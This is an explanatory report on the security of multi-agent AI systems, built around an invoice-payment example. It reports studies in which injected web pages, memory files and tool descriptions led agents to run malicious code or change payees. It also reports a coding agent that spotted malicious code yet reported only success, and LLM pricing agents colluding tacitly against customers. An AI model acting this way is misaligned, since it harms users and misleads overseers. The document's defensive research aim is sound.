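A careful developer can use all of these mechanisms. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) examined how much of this protection five protocols require: MCP, A2A, two protocols that are both abbreviated ACP, and one they call the Agent Negotiation Protocol (ANP). The Agent Network Protocol has the same initials but a different name, so the ANP results may not apply to it.

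They wrote down 11 principles. Eight concern security:

- agents can prove their identity;
- nobody can forge a description of an agent's or tool's abilities;
- delegation never widens authority;
- outside text can't change an agent's instructions;
- sensitive actions need explicit consent;
- every operation leaves a record;
- errors lead to the safer outcome;
- credentials stop working when a session closes.

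Two more require well-defined messages and a complete description of how sessions begin, pause and end. The last requires these properties to hold when a system combines protocols.

For each protocol, the researchers collected the clauses that impose a duty and noted whether the text requires, recommends or permits it. They found 37 such clauses in MCP's documents. They translated the clauses into TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough that a program can explore every state the system can reach. The model includes steps that follow the protocol, accidents such as an expired login, and actions by an attacker. When the program reaches a state that breaks a principle, it prints the steps that led there, and the researchers can try the same steps on real software.

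The delegation principle is the rule from the €5,000 example. A2A doesn't specify how much authority an agent may pass on, so an agent in the model can delegate an ability it never received, and the check fails.

Zheng and Zhang report 33 violations across the five protocols, but not all of them are bugs. Some are failures to follow a protocol's own rules. For example, MCP required servers to clean up the output of their tools, but the official software library didn't do so when the researchers looked. Others are cases where a protocol has no rule on something the researchers think it should cover, such as consent and record-keeping in A2A. A company can add those protections itself, and A2A deliberately leaves many of them to ordinary web security. The count is also hard to turn into a rate, because the study may not have tested every protocol against every principle. Five protocols and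 11 principles would make 55 tests, but they report that one of the ACPs failed 4 of 7 principles checked.

The models have only two or three agents and two abilities. A failure in a small model is a real failure of the rules as the researchers formalised them, but a pass doesn't prove that a larger system is safe. Evidence about real software is still limited. The paper mentions 42 tests on working implementations, but describes the testing as ongoing and withholds the details until developers have had time to respond. Its results also predate MCP's July 2026 revision, which removed sessions.

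### When a system combines protocols

The furniture maker's orchestrator uses MCP to read records and A2A to delegate work, so it bridges the two protocols. Analysing either protocol alone misses what happens between the tool's result and the delegated task.

Zheng and Zhang built five models of such combinations and checked 21 properties, of which 20 failed. In one model, text from a compromised tool reaches the bridge, which then delegates more authority than anyone granted. In another, an action that needs the user's consent under one protocol goes through a second protocol with no consent step, so the bridge becomes a confused deputy. Chains of tool servers, where a client connects to one server that forwards requests to another, failed all five of their checks. The client trusts the second server only because it trusts the first, and cannot check the second itself. Neither protocol records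 the bridge's own operations, which makes it harder to find the cause of a failure.

The problem is probably less severe than the result of 20 out of 21 suggests, because no protocol sets rules for bridges, so a model built from the specifications contains a bridge with almost no protection. The failures show that a developer can follow every specification and still build an unsafe system, but not how many companies have done so. The orchestrator could avoid the first failure by requiring a delegation credential for every task it creates, whatever the tool result contains.

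### Comparing the risks of four protocols

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues at the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, 2026) compares MCP, A2A, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol. It lists 12 weaknesses that can arise when an operator sets up, runs or updates an agent, rates the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 3, and multiplies the two ratings. A product of 6 or 9 is high risk, 3 or 4 is medium, and 1 or 2 is low.

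ANP had the lowest risk at the setup stage because its identifiers are tied to cryptographic keys. A2A was in the middle, and MCP and Agora had the highest risk. Agora lets agents declare their own identities, and a false protocol document can spread from one agent to the next. Once agents were running, MCP and Agora again had high overall risk, and A2A had moderate risk. No protocol had low risk throughout.

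The researchers based their ratings on reading the designs, because they had few real incidents to count. Some ratings reflect what a protocol permits more than what a careful company would do. For example, the researchers mark A2A down for long-lived tokens with broad permissions, but the furniture maker can use A2A with tokens that last five minutes. They also state that A2A's cards aren't signed, whereas version 1.0 makes signatures optional. A company that checks signatures should face a lower risk from altered cards than the rating suggests.

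The two studies seem to disagree about ANP, which Zheng and Zhang call the least mature of their five protocols. The studies may be describing different documents, as the two names suggest. Even if they cover the same protocol, it could have strong identities and vague rules for everything else. Both studies identify revoking credentials as a weak point, which a company can work on without waiting for a new standard.

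Anbiaee and colleagues also ran an experiment on MCP, which doesn't bind a tool's name to the company that provides it. They connected a client to two servers, one run by the approved payment provider and the other by an attacker, that offered payment tools with the same name. When the client picked the first match, it used the attacker's tool in all 100 trials if the attacker's server was listed first, and in none if it was listed second. When the client chose by description, it always picked the tool with the better description. When the descriptions were identical and it chose at random, it picked the attacker's tool 52 times.

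Because these figures follow almost directly from the selection rules, they don't measure how often this happens in practice, but they do show that nothing in the protocol prevents it. The researchers suggest tying each tool to its provider with a signature. Until a standard requires this, the furniture maker's orchestrator can identify each tool by its server's address and its name, and allow payments only through the server it has approved.

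### What a reputation can add

Signatures and credentials don't show whether a new supplier's agent gives honest answers or whether its timber arrives, which may be what the furniture maker most wants to know. Past conduct is some evidence of both. If 100 earlier orders all went well, a fault rate above about 3 per cent is unlikely, provided the next order resembles the earlier ones. A good record is also worth money, which gives its owner a reason to protect it. In an experiment published in 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues had an established eBay seller offer matched lots of old postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8 per cent more under the usual name.

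A supplier's incentive to deliver depends on future business. A supplier that expects 30 more orders, each with a profit of €300, would risk €9,000 in future profit by keeping €4,150 for timber it never delivers. A seller who plans to disappear has no future profit to lose, and could build up a good record with small orders before taking one large payment. Anbiaee and colleagues describe the same pattern in agents and tools that behave well until others depend on them and then change.

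If an agent with a bad record can easily return under a new name, a clean record means very little. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that communities respond by distrusting every newcomer, which penalizes honest newcomers for what others did. One operator can also create hundreds of agents that praise each other. John Douceur called this a Sybil attack in 2002 and argued that it is practically always possible unless a central authority vouches that each identity is distinct. A cryptographic identifier doesn't solve the problem, because a program can generate new keys in a fraction of a second. A deposit, a registered company or a long-standing contract is harder to replace.

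An agent's reputation is attached to its name or key, but if it is based on a language model, its behaviour comes from the model, its instructions and its tools. The supplier can replace all three overnight and keep the same card, a problem that doesn't arise with eBay sellers. The card has a version number, but the supplier sets it, and the card doesn't have to name the model. After a change, 100 good answers from the old agent are weak evidence about the new one. The furniture maker could repeat a few questions with known answers whenever the version number changes, and occasionally at other times.

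The timber company's own reputation is more durable, because the company remains responsible for its debts and deliveries whichever model it uses. A good reputation can justify a larger order or a smaller deposit. It shouldn't exempt the supplier from the bank account check, because a forged change of account would do the most damage with the supplier the buyer trusts most.

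## How can one agent manipulate another, and what limits the damage?

A signature or login shows who sent a message, but the sender may not have written everything in it. If the timber supplier's agent copies a haulier's note into its reply, the furniture maker receives the haulier's words from an authenticated agent with a good reputation. *HDP* (2026), which proposes signed records of who delegated a task to an agent, acknowledges that such records don't prevent prompt injection. They can help an investigator work out afterwards on whose authority the agent acted.

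### How a stranger's text gains authority

Prompt injection works because a language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text. Developers label each part with its source, such as the user or a tool, and train the model to give some sources more weight than others. This makes the model less likely to obey an instruction hidden in an invoice, but it is a learned tendency that no software enforces.

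*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that models asked to inspect their context can recognise a forged claim of authority, yet in some configurations they still act on it by making a tool call. The paper argues that software outside the model should decide which calls run. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), a study of coding agents, attributes the problem to how developers design agents, not to a bug. Developers want an agent to follow a project's documentation, so an instruction planted there looks like part of the task.

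Delegation makes the labels less informative, because a label shows only the last sender. When the reader agent summarises an invoice for the payment agent, the payment agent's model sees a message from another agent, with nothing to mark which words came from the invoice. The surrounding software can also mislabel the source. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) found that all six coding-agent programs it tested could present text from a tool to the model as if the user had written it.

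Suppose an outsider adds a line to the supplier's invoice that asks for payment to a different account. The reader agent may ignore the line, or it may obey and put the new account in its record. It may also accurately report that the invoice asks for payment to a new account. The payment agent then trusts the request because it came through the reader agent, and changes the payee, even though the reader agent neither obeyed the outsider nor made a mistake in its summary.

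### Facts, descriptions and memories

The outsider can use false information instead of an instruction, such as a forged letter stating that the supplier changed banks in May. A filter that looks for commands will find none in the letter. The payment agent would change the account, as an honest clerk might, because a company should pay its supplier at the supplier's current bank.

An Agent Card or a tool description can mislead an agent before work begins. A false description may attract tasks that the agent behind it can't do or shouldn't get, and the text may also contain instructions to the agent reading it. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed the same harmful instructions in different parts of a coding agent's surroundings. When the instructions were in a tool description, an agent running on GPT-5.4 carried out six of the seven harmful tasks between 67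 and 100 per cent of the time. When they were in the project's README file, it carried out only two of the seven more than 17 per cent of the time. Tool descriptions may have so much influence because agents read them to learn how to act.

Guo and colleagues tested only tool descriptions, but agent cards probably carry a similar risk, because an A2A client's model reads the skills on a card for a similar purpose. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* that their own attacks on test systems built with MCP and A2A succeeded with little effort.

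Shared memory lets a single message affect later jobs. If an agent saves a supplier's claim that "accounts has already approved the new bank details", the payment agent may read the note a month later and mistake it for the company's own record. *Bad Memory* (2026) measured how often text planted in memory files influenced agents in later sessions. The attack succeeded in 18.3 per cent of trials with Claude Opus 4.7, 22.5 per cent with GPT-5.2 and 41.6 per cent with GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 resisted every time in nine of the twelve test conditions, but in the other three the attack worked 70 to 80 per cent of the time. In one case, Opus 4.7 identified a planted rule and refused to follow it, but left the user to delete it, so the rule was still in memory for the next session. Wibowo and Polyzos recommend treating every memory store as a trust boundary, limiting who can write to it and checking whatever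 an agent retrieves from it.

Sometimes an outsider can get private information from an agent simply by asking for it. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), a professor's agent answered separate questions about when the professor was free. In every run it also named the events on the calendar, and together the answers exposed the week's schedule. Each request looked harmless, and no agent could see the conversations the others were having. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked openly suspicious. The furniture maker's enquiry agent could likewise reveal who approves payments and when that person is on holiday if strangers asked it one question at a time.

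### Early experiments

Research on manipulation between agents began with self-replicating prompts. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that an injected instruction could copy itself from one agent to the next, even when the agents didn't share all their messages.

The next year, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested three open-source toolkits for building agent teams: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. The user asked for an ordinary task that involved opening a web page, and the researchers measured how often a malicious page got the team to run harmful code. Depending on the toolkit and layout, it did so 45 to 64 per cent of the time, averaged across models. Established injection attacks almost never worked on the same teams. (The range is approximate. For one AutoGen layout, the results for the individual models average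 about 77 per cent, while the paper gives 58.)

Teams of agents were less safe than the model they were built on. When a user openly asked GPT-4o to run such code, it refused 72 per cent of the time and never ran it, but teams built on GPT-4o ran it after visiting the page. Triedman and colleagues explain this as another case of the confused deputy. A sub-agent reads the outsider's text and reports back, and the orchestrator trusts the report as the sub-agent's own work. In several runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning into it, but reported only success to the orchestrator, which then had the code run.

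In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models, each operating an agent with access to a computer's command line, would run malicious software. Seventeen did so when a user asked, 15 when the request was in a document they retrieved, and all 18 when another agent asked. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. However, only one model ran the software for another agent but not for a user, so the comparison between users and agents depends on that model. The figures also don't measure how often each model complied.

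### Tests on current models

All these models are old, and some newer ones resist the same kind of attack much better. Guo and colleagues tested eight agents with one fixed attack text, planted in material the agents would read during long tasks. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the agent had read the text.

| Model | Coding | Office work | Using tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
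| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6% |

The choice of model evidently matters, and so does the task. GPT-5.4 gave way about twice as often in short coding tasks as in long ones (23.8 against 10.7 per cent), so a short job such as reading an invoice may be more vulnerable. When GPT-5.4 didn't give way in the tool-use tests, it ignored the planted text two-thirds of the time and flagged or refused it the rest of the time, so a company may never learn of an attack that its agents resisted.

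Testing a defence only against fixed attacks makes it look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack, as the title of *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) suggests. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write attacks against GPT-4o. Its attacks then succeeded against GPT-5.4 in a third of 30 tests, while three fixed attacks in the same places never did.

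Human attackers also adapt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate is a problem if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance, someone who sent 200 messages would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), a single request never extracted secret information from a small A2A system in five trials, but repeating the request up to 15 times succeeded in three trials out of five. Five trials are far too few for a reliable rate, but the results illustrate why a system should limit how often a stranger can try.

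It is less clear whether passing a harmful request through another agent makes a model more likely to comply. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) tested models from four developers on harmful requests, both in their original wording and as rewritten by a planner agent. Rewriting raised compliance from 8.9 to 27.8 per cent for the Gemini model and from 17.8 to 25.6 per cent for Claude. Compliance rose less for DeepSeek and fell slightly for the GPT model. These smaller differences may not be real, because the answers were judged by another model, which agreed with human annotators on 86 per cent of 14 clear cases.

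### Forged records and cheap readers

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested two current products, Claude Code and Codex. They asked questions about 180 invented facts and supplied a folder containing the genuine record and forgeries that contradicted it. The forgeries had flaws that a careful reader could notice. In Claude Code, when Claude Opus 5 read the files itself, it gave the forged answer once in 180 trials with each of two kinds of forgery. When it had to rely on a report from a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it gave the forged answer 20 times with one kind and 75 times with the other. When a second copy of Opus 5 read the files instead, it never gave the forged answer. In Codex, a similar switch to a cheaper reader raised the count from 0 to 44.

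Much of the damage seems to come from what the summary leaves out. Opus 5 noticed in all 180 trials that one kind of forgery lacked a proper source, but Haiku mentioned this in only 96 of its summaries. Opus 5 gave the forged answer 64 per cent of the time when Haiku left the warning out, and 22 per cent when Haiku included it. The researchers didn't control what Haiku wrote, so the cases without a warning may also have been harder in other ways.

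The paper's title overstates its results. With one kind of forgery, Haiku gave the forged answer 136 times alone and 75 times when paired with Opus 5, so Opus 5 must have corrected some of Haiku's errors. Strong models working alone also accepted some forgeries. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted one kind 172 times out of 180. The researchers also forced the orchestrators to delegate, whereas in normal use an orchestrator can open a suspicious file itself. The attack didn't work in a code repository, where a check takes one search.

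Even so, the experiment suggests that a report's apparent source affects whether models accept it. When Wang and Mannby presented a false report as a sub-agent's result, models adopted it 85 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when the same report arrived as a message from a peer. The models resisted explicit injected instructions wherever the researchers tried them. If this holds more widely, developers have made more progress against injected instructions than against false reports, and the forged letter about a new bank is now the more serious threat to the furniture maker.

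Being good at a task may not help an agent much in resisting bad advice about it. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested agents with an outside adviser that was sometimes malicious, and found no significant relation between how well a model did alone and how well it did with bad advice. The models could generally tell that malicious suggestions were worth less than helpful ones, but the malicious advice still influenced them. Good advice improved their results, so an agent told to ignore its colleagues would lose that benefit.

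### Fixing the plan before reading the invoice

Since a model can't reliably separate instructions from data, some designs have software do it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such design, called CaMeL. It sets a fixed plan based on the trusted request before any model reads untrusted text. A quarantined model with no access to tools then reads that text and returns only values. Ordinary software tracks where each value came from and checks that origin before running a tool call.

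Suppose the finance manager asks the system to pay the invoice for order 7731 if it matches the order. A planning model that sees only this request could write a short program:

```
invoice = fetch_invoice(order="7731")
amount  = extract(invoice, "amount due", type=number)
order   = fetch_order("7731")
account = supplier_accounts[order.supplier]

if amount == order.total:
    pay(account, order.total)
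else:
    hold_and_ask_accounts(invoice, order)
```

The `extract` line calls the quarantined model. If the invoice contains an instruction to pay another account, this model may well follow it, but it has no payment tool, and the software accepts only a number from it. The planning model never receives the invoice, so the supplier's text can't add a step to the program either.

The software also labels each value with its source. Here, `amount` comes from the supplier's invoice, and `account` comes from the company's own list. A value computed from several others inherits all their labels, so outside text doesn't become trusted when the program combines it with the company's data. The company then requires that the account passed to the `pay` tool come only from its list. If a badly written plan took the account from the invoice, the software would refuse the call, even if the number had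 the right format and the quarantined model had copied it correctly.

A fixed plan and labels guard against different failures. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) defines instruction integrity as every action tracing back to an instruction from an authenticated user. Data flow integrity means that the values in a tool call obey rules about where they came from and where they may go. An agent can maintain instruction integrity and still violate data flow integrity. If the manager asks for an email to the timber supplier about open invoices, sending the email is legitimate, but the text might include another supplier's prices. A label on those prices lets the software stop the email.

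The protection makes the system less useful. The planner has to know the steps in advance, which is easy for a routine invoice but impossible for a request such as "do whatever the supplier's letter asks". In that case, the manager has to let the letter determine some of the steps, and a dishonest author can misuse that authority. The design also adds model calls, and someone has to write rules for every tool. Rules that are too strict add to approval fatigue.

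### Permissions, typed messages and filters

Simpler defences cover part of the same ground:

| Defence | Effect on an instruction to change the payee | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent that reads the invoice can't make payments | A request to an agent that can |
| Typed messages | The record has no place for a sentence | A false value of the right type |
| Filtering model | The filter removes or blocks the text | Text the filter considers harmless |
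| Information-flow tracking | The payment tool refuses an account from outside | A false value from a permitted source |

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its job requires. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a team of supervisor, researcher, validator and executor agents and tested what happened when an attack reached an agent with few permissions. They separately counted how often an attack corrupted an agent's judgement and how often it led to an unauthorised action. Fixed authorisation rules could contain a compromised agent even after the models' judgement had failed. Adding a layer of monitoring reduced false alarms about hijacked agents from 49 to 7 per cent without weakening this protection.

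Developers usually have to set up these limits themselves. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) examined four widely used agent frameworks and found no built-in confinement in three and only partial confinement in the fourth. The paper also describes a product from the security vendor VotalAI that follows its recommendations, which creates a possible incentive to find gaps, although the frameworks it evaluated are public.

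Typed messages restrict each field to one kind of value, such as a number, a date or a choice from a list. An order number field can't contain an argument about why the account check doesn't apply. This protection disappears if the developers add a free-text "notes" field, which is tempting because real invoices contain exceptions. Types also can't show whose account a number belongs to, because an impostor's account number has the same format as the supplier's. The furniture maker can avoid this problem by leaving the account out of the reader agent's record.

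Filtering models inspect text before another agent reads it. The listening agent that Gosmar and Dahl tested caught most attacks but also flagged about one harmless message in nine. A stricter filter can deprive the agent of information it needs. *ATrust* (2026) addresses this by trusting the user's request and admitting each piece of outside text only if a trained filter judges it relevant to the task. This would remove an unrelated command, but it could admit false bank account details when the task is to pay an invoice, because those details are relevant to the payment.

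*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents and found that combining four architectural defences reduced the attacks' success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. The remaining risk might be acceptable for a system that sorts mail, but not for one that can transfer money to any account.

### What the supplier can still change

In the reworked invoice process, nothing the supplier writes can change the payee. The orchestrator takes the supplier's name from the purchase order and the account from the company's list, which neither the reader agent nor the payment agent can edit. An impostor would have to get the list changed, so changes to it need their own procedure. A letter or an email can open a request, but only a person who has called the supplier can complete it. This would also stop the forged letter about a new bank, because the procedure doesn't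 depend on a model detecting the forgery.

The supplier can still influence what the program does, because it chooses the figure on the invoice. The program pays if that figure matches the order and holds the payment if it doesn't. A hostile supplier could repeatedly send wrong figures to keep the accounts staff busy, but it couldn't use them to raise the payment, because the program pays the total from the order.

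Some invoices have no order to compare them with. Suppose a mechanic repairs a saw without agreeing a price beforehand, works for five hours and bills for eight. The amount is a number in the right field, and its label correctly shows that it came from the mechanic. An information-flow rule can cap such payments or require a person's approval, but it can't be used to check how long the repair took. The company needs evidence from another source for that, such as the workshop's record of when the mechanic arrived and left.

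The same applies to text answers. The reply that the workshop manager had ordered express delivery came from the right agent, through the right channel, and triggered no tool call. Someone in accounts could still believe it and approve €160 that nobody had agreed to pay.

### Validators that read the same text

A validator is also a model that reads messages, so text that misleads a worker can mislead it too. Wang and Mannby tested a chain in which an attacker misled a worker, which then reported to another model that gave the final answer. The final model repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases, but it was never wrong when the worker was honest. Even models that the researchers couldn't mislead directly, such as Opus 5, repeated the worker's errors. When the researchers gave the final model the original source, it made no errors in 780 trials.

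Two simpler measures also worked in a setting like that of Claude Code and Codex, where agents search real files. Without a check, the system gave the forged answer in 15 of 40 trials. A validator that required a quotation from the original record reduced this to 3, and one that warned that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. With so few trials, the difference between the two measures could easily be due to chance.

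Giving the validator the original source protects it from a bad summary but exposes it to any instructions in the source. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code doesn't receive tool results, partly for this reason. The furniture maker can avoid most of this trade-off by splitting the check. A program that doesn't use a model compares the amount with the order and looks up the account. If anything still needs interpretation, a model without tools reads the invoice and returns "matches", "doesn't match" or "unclear". A planted instruction could still produce a false "matches", so a payment should never be released on that answer alone.

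The validator's replies need the same care because they are also messages between agents. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that a malicious critique can lead a worker to drop its safety constraints as part of an apparent improvement to its work. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists related risks, such as an approval agent that treats another agent's stated confidence as independent evidence, or two compromised agents that vouch for each other. If the reader agent reports an amount with "99 per cent confidence", the orchestrator should remove the confidence figure before passing the record to the validator, since whoever influenced the amount may also have influenced the confidence.

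## Can cooperating agents collude?

Two agents can vouch for each other without outside interference. Suppose the payment agent again proposes €4,650 for the €4,150 order, and the validator approves it with the purchase order in its context. The approval alone doesn't show collusion, because other causes would leave the same verdict in the log.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
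| Legitimate cooperation | The agents agreed on the higher amount because the workshop manager had ordered €500 of extra timber | The manager confirms the order |
| Shared mistake | Both agents counted a refundable €500 deposit as part of the price | The validator makes the same mistake whoever submits the record |
| Manipulation | Text in the invoice led both agents to accept the higher amount | The validator refuses the payment once someone removes the text |
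| Collusion | The agents coordinated for a goal of their own | The validator approves the amount from this payment agent but refuses it from others |

Researchers draw the line in different places. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, define collusion in a team as coordination by some of its agents that steers the result away from the team's assigned objective. They measure it by the damage. If *F* scores a result by the assigned objective, a group of agents is collusive to degree Δ when

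*F*(normal result) − *F*(result with the group's choices) ≥ Δ.

Collusion costs the furniture maker €500, but a shared mistake would cost the same, so the formula can't separate them without other evidence of coordination. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they infer collusion from behaviour rather than intent. Economists who study pricing programs often use a broader definition, which counts any price above the competitive level as collusion if the programs reached it without humans designing them to.

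Agents can collude explicitly, by exchanging messages that settle what each will do, or tacitly, by adapting to what they see the others do without ever discussing it. For example, the pricing agents of two timber suppliers might both keep their quotes high because the last time one cut its price, the other did too. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) points out that antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so tacit collusion between programs may be legal even though customers pay more.

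The risk also depends on which agents collude. A reader agent and a payment agent that colluded would still have to get the payment past the validator, but if the payment agent colluded with the validator, the workflow would lose that check.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists three ways in which groups of agents fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Unlike agents that miscoordinate or fight, which cooperate too little, colluding agents cooperate well at someone else's expense. Collusion is awkward to prevent because an agent that can predict its partners and keep its commitments is better at both collusion and honest teamwork. The paper includes commitment and trust among its seven risk factors.

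### When betrayal doesn't pay

Economists explain tacit collusion with a repeated game. Suppose two timber suppliers sell to the same customers every month. If they compete, each earns a monthly profit of *N* = 10 (in thousands of euros). If both keep prices high, each earns *C* = 15. A supplier that undercuts the other's high price takes most of the customers and earns *D* = 20 for one month. After that, the two compete forever.

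Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of €1 of next month's profit. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower if the suppliers are impatient or the market might disappear before next month. A supplier that goes on colluding earns

*C* + δ*C* + δ²*C* + … = *C* / (1 − δ),

while one that betrays its partner now earns

*D* + δ*N* / (1 − δ).

Collusion holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

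δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*).

The threshold here is (20 − 15) / (20 − 10) = 0.5. At δ = 0.6, colluding is worth 37.5 and betraying 35, so the high price lasts. At δ = 0.4, colluding is worth 25 and betraying about 26.7, so the high price collapses.

The calculation assumes that each supplier can see the other's price, that both expect the punishment, and that neither knows of a last month. If both knew that the market would close in December, both would compete in December. They would then have no punishment to fear in November, so they would compete then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. When the condition holds, collusion can last, but the suppliers might never reach the high price, because competing every month is also stable.

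Pricing agents fit these assumptions fairly well, since a few sellers meet repeatedly, can often see each other's prices, and have no agreed end date. A validator that the orchestrator calls once doesn't fit them, because it has no next period (so δ is zero), no memory of earlier betrayals, and no profit to earn.

However, a worker and a validator might collude without any threat of punishment if they share a goal. Suppose both agents' instructions define success as the number of invoices paid. The validator then gains nothing by refusing a payment, so *D* is no higher than *C* and the condition holds even at δ = 0. The repeated game explains how agents with separate interests can sustain collusion, but a shared goal is the more likely cause of collusion by a validator.

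### Pricing agents that nobody told to collude

The best-known experiment with language models is by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two GPT-4 agents each set the price of one firm's product for 300 periods. In every period, each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written for itself the period before. The agents couldn't message each other. Fish and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own firm's long-run profit, but not how demand worked or that its competitor was a program.

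With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92. The researchers ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. The first included a reminder not to do anything that undermines profitability. Profits in those runs ended close to the monopoly level, and some prices were above 1.92. The second included a note that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices in those runs were lower but still averaged 1.69. A company could easily choose the first version without intending to harm its customers.

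These agents colluded without being prompted to. Their assigned goal rewarded high prices, but they found those prices on their own.

One possible reason is that some of the agents' written plans warned against starting a price war. To test whether such warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, or about 5 per cent of the monopolist's markup over cost. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. The agents also tended to raise and lower their prices with the competitor's, as they would if they were rewarding and punishing each other, although the response faded over several periods.

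The result also held with a newer model than GPT-4. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive level.

Another of their tests fits the repeated game less well. A lower discount factor should make collusion harder, so the researchers told some agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price hardly changed (1.685, against 1.689 without this instruction). The instruction didn't specify a discount factor, so the agents may have remained patient enough to collude. They also mentioned price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction made them think about the future.

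In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied patience more directly by telling agents based on DeepSeek-R1 to maximise profit over longer or shorter horizons. Two patient agents raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level, while two short-sighted ones hardly raised them, as the formula predicts. The researchers again did not tell the agents to collude, but colluding served the patient agents' goal.

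### Markets with unlike sellers

In Fish and colleagues' main experiment, both sellers used the same model and instructions. Real competitors probably differ in both, and Keppo and colleagues tested which differences matter. One of the opponents in their tests was a Q-learning program, an older kind of pricing software that learns by trial and error.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
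|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of the differences weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to set the high price and the smaller one followed it.

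The effect of having four sellers seems to depend on the model. Lee put four agents in a market like the one in Fish and colleagues' experiment, with cheap models from four developers. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions mentioned only long-run profit, not coordination or undercutting. Under Lee's demand formula, *N* is 0.082, *C* is 0.201 and the most profitable betrayal earns about 0.355, so the threshold is about 0.56. Lee measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the profit under competition and 1 is the monopoly profit.

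Markets of four Claude Haiku 4.5 agents averaged 0.79 on this scale, compared with 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.24 for DeepSeek's model and −0.15 for GPT-5 nano. The GPT agents scored below zero because they charged so much that many customers stopped buying, not because they competed. Their average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05.

Mixing developers did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with two Gemini agents and two Claude agents reached 0.92, higher than either model alone. The market with one agent from each developer fell to 0.02. Lee describes this drop as significant, but it is not after a standard correction for testing seven mixed markets (*p* = 0.117).

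### Private channels inside a team

Unlike competing firms, agents in a workflow are supposed to share an interest. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether some agents would still form a group of their own. In one of their tasks, agents for software engineers divide up a list of jobs. In another, agents run hospital departments that share scarce supplies. The agents discuss the plan on a common message board before each one acts.

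The researchers tested 19 models, each time giving two randomly chosen agents an additional private channel. In the unprompted version, the agents' instructions were otherwise the same as in a control group, and nothing hinted at collusion. In the prompted version, the instructions told the two agents to maximise their joint reward. A judge model scored the private messages for signs of collusion, and the researchers used a formula to measure whether the pair's actions gave it an advantage over the other agents.

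The prompted agents colluded fairly often, and the pair gained an advantage for 15 of the 19 models. Unprompted pairs gained one for 11 of the 19, which is close to what chance would produce if the channel had no effect. Across all the models, Nakamura and colleagues found no statistically reliable gain for unprompted pairs, but the judge's score did rise reliably, by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 5.

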